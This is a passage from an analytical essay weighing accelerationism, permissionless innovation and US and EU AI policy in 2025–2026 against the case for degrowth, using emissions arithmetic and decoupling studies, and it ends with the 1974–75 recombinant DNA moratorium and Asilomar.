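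Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want similar policies but reason from physics. Their name plays on effective altruism, a movement to do the most good possible, many of whose members worry about AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022. He is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Older accelerationists had other aims. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, on the left, wanted to use capitalist technology to move beyond capitalism. Nick Land, on the right, wanted capitalism to run on unchecked, even at humanity's expense.

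*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) sets out the movement's founding argument. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and dissipate more of it. They see life as one result, and intelligence as a faster way for living things to find energy. In their view, companies and states are larger organisms competing for resources, and capitalism is a kind of intelligence that moves resources to whoever uses them best.

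Some accelerationists base their case against regulation on biology. A theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher links how fast a population's average fitness improves to how much its members vary. These accelerationists argue that regulators reduce variety and rely on simple models of a system too complicated to predict, so a society with freer markets should outperform a controlled one over time.

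The argument is weakest where it moves from physics to ethics. Beff Jezos and bayeslord want to follow "the will of the universe". A reader replied beneath their post with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because nature intends her body to nourish other living things. Even if the physics is right, it describes what tends to happen and gives nobody a reason to help bring it about. A contributor to the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports that supporters answer this by saying it is pointless to fight the universe, but if the outcome is inevitable, a movement to promote it is unnecessary too.

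The argument from biology is also incomplete, because variety improves a population only if selection removes the failures. Markets select for profit, and a company can be highly profitable while harming people who aren't its customers.

Andreessen and e/acc also disagree about whether the future must serve people. Andreessen insists that the union of technology and markets serves people. Beff Jezos and bayeslord have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and expect intelligence to move into other materials to spread through space. If machines flourished without people, that would be a catastrophe by Andreessen's stated values but might count as a success by theirs.

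### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, offers a more practical version in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). He argues that inventors generally shouldn't need official approval before they release something new. In his view, governments should allow experiments by default and deal with problems as they arise, and anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance should have to prove the need for it. He complains, for example, that in 2013 the American drug regulator stopped the company 23andMe from marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test, and later let only a limited version return.

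Thierer accepts that governments should restrict private ownership of uranium and bazookas, and that human cloning raises harder questions than most inventions. He thinks precaution makes sense when the harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and when officials have weighed the costs of acting against the benefits. Otherwise he prefers education, industry standards, social pressure and lawsuits after harm occurs.

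Asbestos shows a weakness in these criteria. The harm was physical, irreversible and, for many thousands of workers, fatal. But the diseases typically take decades to appear, so an official in the early years could not have called the harm immediate, and might not have called it highly probable. The criteria work well for dangers like bazookas, but they are weakest for harms that appear late, where Collingridge's dilemma is strongest.

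Thierer also attacks an easy target, a version of the precautionary principle that bars an innovation until its developers prove it will cause no harm at all. Almost nothing would pass that test, and the usual, milder version would allow much more. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a blog essay on Technology Liberation Front, he grants that the principle comes in many versions and that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm. Without one, moving the burden of proof settles less than it appears to, because the two sides can still disagree about what anyone has to prove.

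### Growth with an active state

Many people who want faster growth also want government to do more. In *Abundance* (2025), the American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that their own side of politics has made it too hard to build things. California's voters approved a high-speed railway between Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2008, but no train has yet run on it. Klein and Thompson blame zoning, slow environmental reviews and prolonged litigation for shortages of homes, clean power and transport. Unlike Andreessen, who mostly wants the state out of the way, they want officials to clear these obstacles so that the state can build, and to fund more ambitious research.

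Klein and Thompson reject degrowth. Mike Packard, an environmentalist who supports it, complains in *Rejecting the rejection of degrowth* (Resilience, 2026) that they spend about two pages on it and don't engage with its ideas. He says the dispute is over their premise that people, not nature, impose the limits to growth.

A housing shortage caused by zoning is a man-made limit, and an advocate of degrowth could join Klein and Thompson in removing it, since flats near a railway station let people live well with fewer cars. But planning reform can't raise the amount of carbon dioxide the atmosphere can hold before the climate becomes dangerous. Klein and Thompson therefore have to argue that clean technology will spread fast enough to keep a growing economy within that limit. If that turns out to be false, they would still have a case for building more solar farms, but not for dismissing degrowth.

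### Faster AI as American policy

Donald Trump brought much of this thinking into government. In December 2024 he named the venture capitalist David Sacks his "AI and crypto czar". In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which Sacks signed with two other officials. It contained more than 90 measures to speed up AI development, build data centres and power supplies, and spread American technology abroad. Officials proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. They also proposed testing advanced models for national-security risks, which fits Thierer's thinking better than Andreessen's.

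On the same day, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres, broadly those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million. He told agencies to look for ways to shorten environmental review and to make federal land available. In December 2025 he moved against state AI laws. Because a president can't repeal state laws by decree, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, threatened states' broadband funding, and asked for a draft law that Congress could pass to override them, with exceptions such as child safety.

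Sacks left the post in March 2026 but still advises the president. Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’* (2026) quotes his argument that a pause would not make America safer and would "hand the frontier to China". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said AI companies are responsible for safety and called the public's fears a "panic". The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, objects in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that he has extensive investments in AI and steered policy to benefit the industry. His investments don't refute his arguments, but they are a good reason for someone else to check them.

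By December 2026 the administration's stated aim was the same, but its conduct had changed. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Trump still rejects broad regulation and promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Yet in June he signed an order to give the government more visibility into models before release, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The same month the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its new models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone, after what it described as about 90 minutes' warning. This account comes from Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article hostile to regulation.

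On 29 September, six companies (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI) signed a White House accord on safety. They promised four layers of checks, including internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no sign that it is legally binding. Days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. He put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who succeeded Sacks as AI czar, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026).

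The companies did not agree on dates until 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines: an internal monitoring team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. This arrangement is close to the voluntary self-regulation that Thierer recommends. Its success depends on whether a company will publish or act on unfavourable findings from an auditor it hired.

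Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027, may go further. Freedom Bunker, relaying Reuters, reports that senators from both parties were already negotiating a bill to let the government block models it deems unsafe, with a right of appeal to the federal courts. Sacks predicts a stricter system, in which a federal department must approve every advanced model. He fears that officials would use it to control what AI systems may tell people about disputed subjects. That is a serious worry about any licensing body, and a good argument for narrow powers and quick appeals. But the Commerce Department took two models offline without a new department and with very little explanation.

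The government also attaches conditions to its protection of the industry that conflict with free-market principles. Thierer welcomed what he called "global innovation arbitrage", the freedom of innovators to move to countries with friendlier rules. By contrast, when a Meta executive said that every large cloud company was considering building data centres abroad because of obstacles at home, Trump warned in November that Washington would penalise companies that did so, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. American policy is accelerationist in its aim, but the government decides who may accelerate, and where, according to national advantage.

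### Europe's retreat from its own timetable

The European Union began from much stricter rules. Its AI Act became law in 2024, with duties that start in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems. For systems such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, the start date would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission argued that companies could not comply properly while the technical standards were unfinished, which implies that it still meant to apply the rules.

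The Commission had made a bigger concession earlier in 2025, when it abandoned a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Victims can still use national law and the EU's general rules on defective products. But accelerationists who follow Thierer want society to handle problems after they appear, and courts are one of the main ways to do that. A government that drops advance checks and also leaves victims with a hard case to prove is reducing protection, not just moving it to a later stage.

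### Does it follow that every technology should go faster?

Growth has made people far healthier and richer, and technology drove most of it, but that doesn't show that any particular technology should be developed faster. The benefits of vaccines and electric light don't justify leaded petrol. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* makes the same point, noting that people can build nuclear power stations or nuclear bombs, and can use image generators for art or for fake pornography. Most critics want a say in which of these happens. Andreessen, an investor, would leave that to markets, where investors have more say than most people.

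An accelerationist can reply that nobody knows beforehand which technologies will turn out like vaccines and which like leaded petrol, so society should try them all and drop the bad ones. This is a good rule for a new phone app, but it works only if people notice the harm in time, can reverse it, and have some way to make the producer stop. Thierer effectively admits this by exempting irreversible catastrophes.

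The charge of murder has a similar defect, because it leaves out the deaths that a delay could prevent. Suppose an AI system for choosing medical treatments would save 10,000 lives a year, and a regulator wants six months of trials first. If the system works, 5,000 people die because of the delay. But the system might have a hidden flaw that would kill 100,000 people before anyone traced the cause. If the trials would catch the flaw, and the chance of a flaw is above 5%, they would save more lives than they lose on average. Someone who is sure the chance is lower should oppose the trials, but that disagreement is about a probability, and calling the regulator a murderer doesn't help estimate it.

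Andreessen's defence of markets leaves out third parties. He writes that when a willing buyer meets a willing seller, both gain or the sale doesn't happen. That is usually true, but the sale can still harm a family living downwind of the power station that supplies them both. Displaced workers can be third parties too. Higher average wages two generations later did not help the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The writer Brian Merchant told 404 Media that they objected to the way factory owners used machinery to force down wages and control workers.

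Andreessen names Romer and Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, among the "patron saints" of his movement. Nordhaus won his half for work on climate change, in which he recommends a carbon tax. In 2011 he, Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn estimated the damage that air pollution from each American industry did to other people. For coal-fired power stations, the damage exceeded the value the industry added to GDP. So the economist behind the 2% figure also found a large industry in which trade between willing buyers and sellers left the country as a whole worse off, at least at the margin where cleaner power could replace it.

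Accelerationists could accept a pollution tax without giving up much. It would give clean technologies an advantage over dirty ones and still let the market choose the winners, as Andreessen wants. But they would have to admit that some technologies should advance more slowly, and that a government has to set the price of pollution.

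## Must rich economies stop growing to stay within environmental limits, and could they?

Advocates of degrowth doubt that a pollution tax would bring in cleaner goods fast enough while rich economies keep growing. They argue that people have already pushed the climate and other natural systems past safe limits, that damage rises with GDP, and that technology lowers the damage per unit of GDP too slowly. They also argue that extra income adds little to wellbeing in rich countries, so these countries should produce and consume less.

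The evidence that the world is exceeding environmental limits is strong. Scientists have defined nine planetary boundaries, including one for nitrogen and phosphorus pollution. Parrique's *A response to Jonathan Aldred* cites a 2025 study by Andrew Fanning and Kate Raworth, who count six of these boundaries as crossed. Across those six, the median overshoot rose from 75% in 2000 to 96% in 2022, and the 38 richest countries caused 44% of the pressure. But Fanning and Raworth also found that the median shortfall in basic needs fell from 47% to 35% over the same years.

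A boundary applies to the whole planet and doesn't specify how much France or Canada may use. Researchers often divide a global limit by population. This is a choice about fairness, and whether rich countries are judged to exceed their share depends heavily on it.

### How much difference growth makes

A simple identity links the size of an economy to its impact:

impact = GDP × impact per unit of GDP

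A country with a GDP of $2.5 trillion that emits 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year emits 0.2 kg per dollar. Its emissions can fall only if it produces less or emits less per dollar. Suppose it has to cut emissions by 7% a year, which would halve them in under ten years. If GDP grows 2% a year, emissions per dollar must fall by 8.8% a year, since 0.93 ÷ 1.02 = 0.912.

| GDP growth per year | Fall in emissions per dollar needed for a 7% cut | Cut in emissions if emissions per dollar fall 5.3% |
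|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.8% | 3.4% |
| 0% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| −1% | 6.1% | 6.2% |

The last column assumes that emissions per dollar fall 5.3% a year, the rate Britain achieved between 2013 and 2019 according to *Is green growth happening?* (Vogel and Hickel, 2023). At that rate, a country growing 2% a year would halve its emissions in 20 years, and a country shrinking 1% a year would cut them by about 72%. But the shrinking economy would end up 45% smaller than the growing one. The growing country could match the shrinking country's emissions by cutting emissions per dollar 8.1% a year.

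This arithmetic assumes that growth has no effect on how quickly an economy gets cleaner. A shrinking economy will do worse than the table suggests if growth pays for clean technology, and better if growth mostly pays for more roads and aircraft.

### Have rich countries cut emissions while growing?

Vogel and Hickel looked for rich countries whose CO2 emissions had fallen steadily from 2013 to 2019 while GDP rose every year. They counted emissions by consumption, which includes the making of imported goods and leaves out exports, so a country couldn't lower its total just by moving its steelworks abroad. Only 11 of 36 countries qualified, among them Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Their emissions fell by an average of 1.6% a year. If each country continued at its own 2013–2019 rate, the 11 would take 223 years on average to cut emissions by 95%.

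They then divided the world's remaining carbon budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C among countries in proportion to population. To stay within their shares, the 11 countries would have had to be cutting emissions by an average of 30% a year by 2025. Britain came closest, but it would still have needed cuts of 16% a year.

Vogel and Hickel conclude that rich countries should reduce demand as well as improve technology, but their benchmark is too severe to favour degrowth. If Britain's emissions per dollar of GDP kept falling 5.3% a year, its GDP would have to drop 11% in a year to cut emissions by 16%. That is about as much as its GDP fell in the 2020 pandemic, and it would have to fall that much again the next year. Degrowth economists usually model planned contractions of 1% to 3% a year.

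Degrowth has a more plausible role in meeting a milder target. Parrique and Cuny calculated what the European Union (EU) would need to do to cut its emissions to 55% below the 1990 level by 2030. With 2% growth, carbon efficiency would have to improve two to four times faster than in the 2010s. If it improved only at its 2010s pace, GDP would have to shrink 2% a year. They counted only emissions within the EU's borders, which are about 20% lower than its carbon footprint.

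Newer counts of decoupling are more favourable. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), from the British think tank Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, covers 113 countries. Between 2015 and 2023, 43 of them cut emissions while their GDP grew, up from 32 in the previous decade, and those 43 produce 46.3% of the world's GDP. The report compares the first and last years, so a country can count as decoupled despite a recession in between. Its more widely quoted figure, that 92% of world GDP comes from economies that have decoupled, includes relative decoupling, where emissions may still be rising.

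Another study, *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions*, fits a curve to each country's emissions and GDP per person. In 49 of 164 countries, emissions now fall as GDP rises. These include the United States, Japan and Germany, but also Burundi, Malawi and North Korea, which are not usually considered examples of green growth.

Global emissions may have only just stopped rising. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Part of the fall comes from the conflict in Iran, which cut oil use, probably only in the short term. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles met two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, which isn't yet enough for a lasting decline. Total CO2 emissions, including those from deforestation, still rose slightly.

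### Romania and Ireland

Parrique thinks the most celebrated cases of decoupling are much weaker than they look. *The Guardian* reported that Romania's greenhouse gas emissions fell 75% between 1990 and 2023 while its economy grew. Parrique points out that much of the fall came during slumps, including 27% in 1990–92, when the communist economy collapsed, and 19% in 1996–99. Romania's carbon footprint per person rose from 3.6 tonnes in 1999 to 4.1 tonnes in 2023, and its material footprint rose 88% between 1992 and 2021.

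The correction is mostly fair, but 1999 is a convenient starting year because it came at the end of a slump. Even at 4.1 tonnes, Romanians are below the world average of about 4.6.

Ireland's record of cutting emissions while growing also depends on the starting year. Our World in Data reported that consumption emissions per person halved between 2005 and 2020 while average income rose 43%. But Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that total emissions rose until the 2008 financial crisis and had only fallen back to about their 1995 level by 2023. Multinational companies inflate Ireland's GDP by booking profits there, so the researchers used a modified measure of national income instead, which grew much less.

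Parrique is right that Ireland didn't achieve sustained decoupling over the whole period, but its emissions did fall after 2008. Ireland now emits about as much as it did in 1995, with a considerably larger economy. This is good evidence that growth need not raise emissions, but it does little to show that rich countries can cut them quickly.

### Beyond carbon

Carbon may be the easiest environmental limit for a growing economy to meet, because a wind farm can replace a coal plant and supply the same electricity. Cutting material use is harder. *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth*, a 2020 review, found that many countries use less material and energy per unit of GDP than they once did, but that none had achieved a sustained fall in total use while growing. Parrique reports in *A response to the World Inequality Lab* that Norway's GDP rose 86% between 1992 and 2021 while its material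 footprint rose 93%. Sweden's GDP rose 95% and its footprint 56%. Both countries employ a large share of their workers in health and education, so moving people into services didn't by itself reduce material use.

These figures measure tonnes, and a tonne of gravel does far less harm than a tonne of pesticide. They support the claim that growing economies still need more material, but they don't show that staying within every boundary requires a smaller GDP. Nitrogen pollution depends largely on how farmers grow food and how much meat people eat, and farming is only a few percent of GDP in rich countries. A government could cut this pollution sharply with little effect on GDP.

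### Does a cleaner economy have to be a smaller one?

Jonathan Aldred, an economist at Cambridge, makes a general version of this argument in "Degrowth as climate policy" (2026). He distinguishes the physical scale of an economy from the money value of what it produces. If a country shrinks its most material-heavy industries, GDP falls only if health care, renewable energy and other growing sectors fail to make up the difference. He prefers policies that reduce harmful consumption directly. He also warns that falling GDP could slow the shift to clean energy, because firms would invest less and governments would collect less tax. He argues that 10% decoupling with no growth is not obviously less realistic than 4% decoupling with 6% degrowth.

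Parrique accepts that the outcome isn't certain, but expects GDP to fall because the cleaner option is usually cheaper. A Fairphone costs €552, compared with €1,329 for an iPhone, and its warranty lasts five years rather than two. If every iPhone owner switched to a Fairphone, manufacturers could make 60% fewer phones. Likewise, cycling and walking add much less to GDP than cars and motorways.

The phone example leaves out what people do with the money they save. Someone who spends several hundred euros a year less on phones will probably spend it on something else, perhaps a flight, so GDP may hardly change. This is one kind of rebound effect. Total output depends mostly on how many hours people work and how much they produce per hour, so GDP would be certain to fall only if people also worked less. Parrique favours shorter hours, and that policy supports his conclusion more strongly than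 the cheaper phones do.

Parrique also cites a scenario from Ademe, the French environment agency, in which people travel 26% less and make half their trips on foot or by bicycle. GDP shrinks for almost a decade, then grows again, and in 2050 is 5.7% below the business-as-usual forecast. He says this equals about four years of lost growth, which implies forecast growth of about 1.4% a year. On that basis, France in 2050 would still be roughly 30% richer under the scenario than it is today. Parrique cautions that the later growth comes from the model's assumption that productivity keeps rising. Even so, the scenario fits Aldred's view at least as well as Parrique's.

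Parrique replies that the real limits on investment are workers, steel and energy, not money, so a country that stops building motorways can use those resources to build railways faster. The argument works when the workers and machines can switch. But if they all switch, they keep producing, and GDP need not fall much. Each hour of work freed by shrinking an industry can go either to green investment or to free time.

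### Does extra income still improve people's lives?

If GDP falls, the harm to people depends on how much they were gaining from it. Many advocates of degrowth hold that wellbeing stops rising after a certain level of growth. *Degrowth*, an article in the journal *Global Sustainability*, repeats this claim.

The best-known evidence that happiness stops rising above a certain income came from Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton in 2010. Using about 450,000 survey responses from Americans, they found that people's everyday mood stopped improving above a household income of roughly $75,000, though their overall rating of their lives kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth later found that mood also kept improving above that level. In 2023 Killingsworth and Kahneman, with Barbara Mellers, reanalysed the data and found that happiness kept rising with income for most people and levelled off only among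 the unhappiest fifth or so.

Extra income adds less to happiness as people get richer. Happiness rises roughly with the percentage change in income, so an extra $1,000 does about as much for someone on $10,000 as an extra $10,000 does for someone on $100,000. This is a strong argument for sharing income more equally, but a weaker one for ending growth.

Richard Easterlin found in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole hadn't become happier as the country grew richer. This supports degrowth, because if people care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours, everyone could slow down together and lose little happiness. Other economists have since found that most countries do get happier as they grow, with the United States as an exception. None of these studies covered a planned, shared fall in income, and people often mind losing something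 more than never having had it.

### Jobs and public budgets without growth

Growth dependence means that an institution works properly only while GDP rises. Employment is the clearest case. If workers produce 1.5% more per hour each year and total output stays flat, after 20 years the economy needs 26% fewer hours of work. If everyone still worked a 40-hour week, about a quarter of jobs would disappear. If people shared the work instead, the week would fall to about 30 hours, and weekly pay could stay the same because each hour would produce a third more. If GDP shrank 1% a year, the week would fall to about 24 hours, but average pay would drop by about 18%.

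Work-sharing therefore solves the problem in theory. In practice, a hospital can't replace a surgeon's missing hours with those of a laid-off car worker, and some low-paid people need all the hours they can get. For these reasons, many degrowth proposals add a job guarantee, under which the state offers work at a living wage to anyone who wants it. A pilot that began in 2020 in the small Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered work to long-term unemployed residents, and researchers found that participants were better off. But the surrounding economy wasn't shrinking on purpose, so the results may not carry over to degrowth. If 5% of a country's workers took guaranteed jobs at 60% of the average wage, and wages made up 55% of GDP, the scheme would cost about 1.7% of GDP before savings on unemployment benefits.

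Public debt is harder to manage because its burden depends on its size relative to GDP. If a government owes one year's GDP and pays 1% interest after inflation, then with 2% growth it can run a deficit of about 1% of GDP before interest without the debt rising relative to GDP. With no growth, it needs a surplus of 1% before interest, and if GDP shrinks 1% a year, it needs a surplus of 2%. Going from the 1% deficit to the 2% surplus would mean finding an extra 3% of GDP while an ageing population was drawing more pensions.

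The models that dominate climate policy can't say much about this. Edwards (2025) explains that they rely on ready-made storylines for future GDP and population. Ecological macroeconomists have built models in which GDP responds to policy, and Parrique describes three:

| Model | Change in GDP | Main policies | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2026–2050 (Zwetsloot and colleagues, 2026) | −35% | 55% less working time, retirement of polluting capital, basic income | Lower poverty, inequality and unemployment |
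| France, 2010–2060 (Briens, 2015) | −50% | 35% fewer hours worked, maximum income, far fewer cars and animal products | Unemployment below 2.5% after 2030, public debt below 60% of GDP, carbon footprint down 79% |
| Six countries, 2022–2032 (Mihci and Attar, 2026) | −27% | 25% shorter hours with no loss of pay, guaranteed and maximum incomes | Emissions down 56%, almost no change in employment |

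These models show that employment can hold up in a shrinking economy if enough policies work together. But the modellers choose the policies and assume that people comply. In Briens's model of France, for example, there is one car for every 20 to 30 people. In the six-country model, if employment and pay held steady while GDP fell 27%, wages that started at 55% of GDP would end at about 75%. The remaining quarter would have to cover profits, rents, and the upkeep of buildings and machines. Owners would resist, and some firms would close.

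Other models are less encouraging. *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (Savin and van den Bergh, 2024) cites a 2020 simulation by D'Alessandro and colleagues in which degrowth reduced inequality but raised the public deficit. It also cites work by Oberholzer finding that shorter working hours threaten economic stability. The results differ mainly because modellers make different assumptions about taxes, pay and investment. No country has carried out a planned contraction, so nobody can check those assumptions against experience.

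### A plan for equal incomes within the limits

In June 2026 the World Inequality Lab, a Paris research group whose members include the economist Thomas Piketty, proposed a different route in its *Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026). Under the plan, national income per person reaches an average of €5,000 a month in every country by 2100. The average employed person works about 1,000 hours a year, down from about 2,100. People eat less meat, forests expand, and education and health take up 43% of all working hours, up from 11%. A global wealth tax, rising to 20% a year on billionaires, and a global income tax of up to 90% help pay for this. With fast decarbonisation, warming reaches 1.8°C, compared with more than 4°C on current trends.

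The plan includes many degrowth policies, but world GDP still quadruples. Chancel and colleagues argue that targeted "sufficiency", meaning shorter hours and less material consumption, can be more effective than a large uniform cut in GDP. Parrique objects that their "uniform degrowth" scenario shrinks the economy without changing what it produces, which is closer to a recession. When he compares scenarios that all include the plan's structural changes, lower incomes do mean less warming:

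| Income per person in 2100 | Change for France since 2020 | Total emissions | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60,000 a year | +54% | 1,075 billion tonnes | 1.8°C |
| €45,000 | +16% | 955 billion tonnes | 1.7°C |
| €30,000 | −22% | 776 billion tonnes | 1.7°C |
| €15,000 | −61% | 553 billion tonnes | 1.5°C |

Parrique is right about the label and the ranking, but the gains are small for the income given up. Halving the income target from €60,000 to €30,000 lowers warming by only about 0.1°C. The speed of the energy transition matters much more. Under the original plan, warming reaches 2.7°C if countries only meet their current pledges and 3.3°C if they only continue existing policies. Degrowth is more valuable as insurance against a slow transition, because cutting output avoids more warming when energy stays dirty.

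Parrique also argues that deeper degrowth scores higher on the Lab's own measure of welfare, which adds the value of free time to income and counts an hour of leisure as worth an hour's pay. At €60,000 for 1,000 hours of work, an hour is worth €60, so the 1,000 hours freed from a 2,000-hour year add another €60,000, for a total of €120,000. Parrique calculates that a €15,000 economy with a 250-hour working year also scores €120,000, and that its cooler climate then puts it ahead.

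By the same rule, an economy in which nobody worked or produced anything would also score €120,000 (2,000 free hours at €60 each). The measure gives a modest life and starvation the same score, so it can't show that €15,000 is enough. People value their first free afternoon more than their fifth free day, and the first €15,000 of income more than the last €15,000.

### What would happen to poorer countries?

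Degrowth applies to rich countries, and poor countries still grow in even the harshest scenario above. Sudan, where income is about €51 a month per person, grows 4.1% a year in the €15,000 scenario and 5.9% a year in the Lab's plan.

World output per person is about €16,000 a year. If everyone shared it equally, people in France, who now average about €39,000, would lose almost 60% of their income. If rich countries stopped growing and everyone else caught up with France, the world economy would have to grow to about 2.4 times its current size, even with no increase in population. Most future growth would therefore happen outside the rich world, and it would have to be clean whatever rich countries decided about their own growth. Making clean technology cheaper everywhere would probably help more with that than lower consumption in Europe, though restraint in rich countries would leave more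 of the carbon budget for others.

Lower consumption in rich countries could also hurt exporters in poorer ones. If Europeans buy fewer clothes and take fewer holidays, factory workers in Bangladesh and hotel staff in Kenya lose income. Degrowth researchers reply that the present trade is a bad deal for poor countries. Parrique (2024), in *A response to Savin and van den Bergh*, cites an estimate that poor countries export 13 units of labour for every unit they import from rich ones. On this view, workers could make more for their own countries instead. But a country that stopped exporting shirts would still need foreign currency for medicines and machinery, so it would need debt relief, aid or new customers before the orders stopped. The Lab's plan would supply enough money, but only if voters in rich countries accepted global taxes that no government now levies.

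### Van den Bergh's alternative

Under van den Bergh's a-growth approach, a government doesn't have to decide whether GDP should fall. It can cap emissions, lower the cap 7% a year and require every large emitter to hold permits. If technology improves quickly enough, the economy grows under the cap; otherwise, output shrinks until emissions fit. The government only has to enforce the cap, so it doesn't need to predict economic growth or how quickly technology will improve. Savin and van den Bergh add that voters will more readily support a strict climate policy that might slow growth than a programme that promises to reduce their income.

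Giorgos Kallis, a leading advocate of degrowth, replied to van den Bergh in 2017 in *Degrowth is anything but a strategy to reduce the size of GDP*, on degrowth.info. He argued that serious climate policy will slow the economy anyway, so people should work out how to slow down while protecting wellbeing. The two camps could therefore support the same emissions limit, but they disagree about whether to plan for the slowdown in advance. Kallis has the stronger argument on planning, because a government that tightens the limit without plans for jobs and pensions may abandon it in the first recession. Van den Bergh's policy instrument is better, though, since a limit on emissions works even if GDP forecasts are wrong.

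### How good is the research on degrowth?

Savin and van den Bergh searched a large database of academic publications for work with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title, and kept 561 studies. They counted 17 that used formal models, 31 that analysed quantitative data and 23 that analysed qualitative data such as interviews. They classed the rest, almost 90%, as opinion. They also found that many case studies were small or unusual, such as studies of two Greek islands and of a Missouri ecovillage with about 30 residents.

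Parrique makes two good objections to the review. First, many relevant studies don't have "degrowth" in their titles. Julia Steinberger, who led a large project on degrowth, says only two of its 33 papers would have qualified. The review also leaves out D'Alessandro's simulation, which uses the word 32 times in seven pages. Second, theory isn't mere opinion, since by the review's standard much of Keynes's main work would be opinion. Parrique slightly overstates his case when he says 507 studies were left in the opinion category. The right number is 490, because he forgets the 17 modelling papers.

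The review therefore gives a fair picture of work published under the name of degrowth, but not of all the evidence that bears on it. The best studies outside the sample mostly measure overshoot, decoupling and the energy people need for a decent life. They support the case for cutting environmental damage, but they rarely test whether a government could shrink an economy fairly. Parrique himself says most degrowth research is theoretical because no one has yet tried to shrink an economy in a coordinated way.

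### Would people vote for it?

Savin and van den Bergh found almost no research on public support in their sample, and the little they found was mostly discouraging. In a 2021 survey of 1,250 Canadians by Tomaselli and colleagues, "sustainable degrowth" drew by far the worst reactions of the terms tested. People liked "green economy" and were neutral about "post-growth" and "steady state economy". Other surveys of citizens and experts found more support for green growth and a-growth than for degrowth.

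The word "degrowth" is part of the reason the idea struggles to win support. Krpan and Basso ran four studies with about 2,400 people in Britain and the United States, and found that support rose when the description stressed good consequences. But this is weak evidence that people would accept degrowth in practice, because they may like shorter hours and better public services and still reject the lower pay, more expensive flights and higher taxes that would come with them.

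Parrique calls degrowth "socially unacceptable but technically straightforward", because a country can cancel flights tomorrow but can't invent a clean aircraft by then. Cancelling flights is straightforward, but it would not be straightforward to run Sweden with 55% less working time and an economy a third smaller while still paying pensions and staffing hospitals.

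## What happened when technologies were deliberately slowed?

Planned degrowth is untested, but scientists and governments have often slowed or stopped individual technologies, and some of those decisions are old enough to judge by their results. De Saille and Medvecky offered four cases from science to support responsible stagnation. Accelerationists point to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where they think caution has led to many deaths.

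### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had discussed the hazards. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

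The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 people attended, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into formal guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

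De Saille and Medvecky describe the moratorium as a year long, though only seven months passed between the letter and the meeting. The industry that grew out of the research doesn't seem to have suffered. Genentech, founded in 1976, had bacteria making human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982. Diabetics used insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime. Nobody knows whether the pause prevented any harm, because the experiments might have been safe without it.

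Berg later thought that publicly funded scientists had to raise such concerns early, because once companies entered the field it would "simply be too late". The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, on which the participants would have found it much harder to agree.

### Human reproductive cloning

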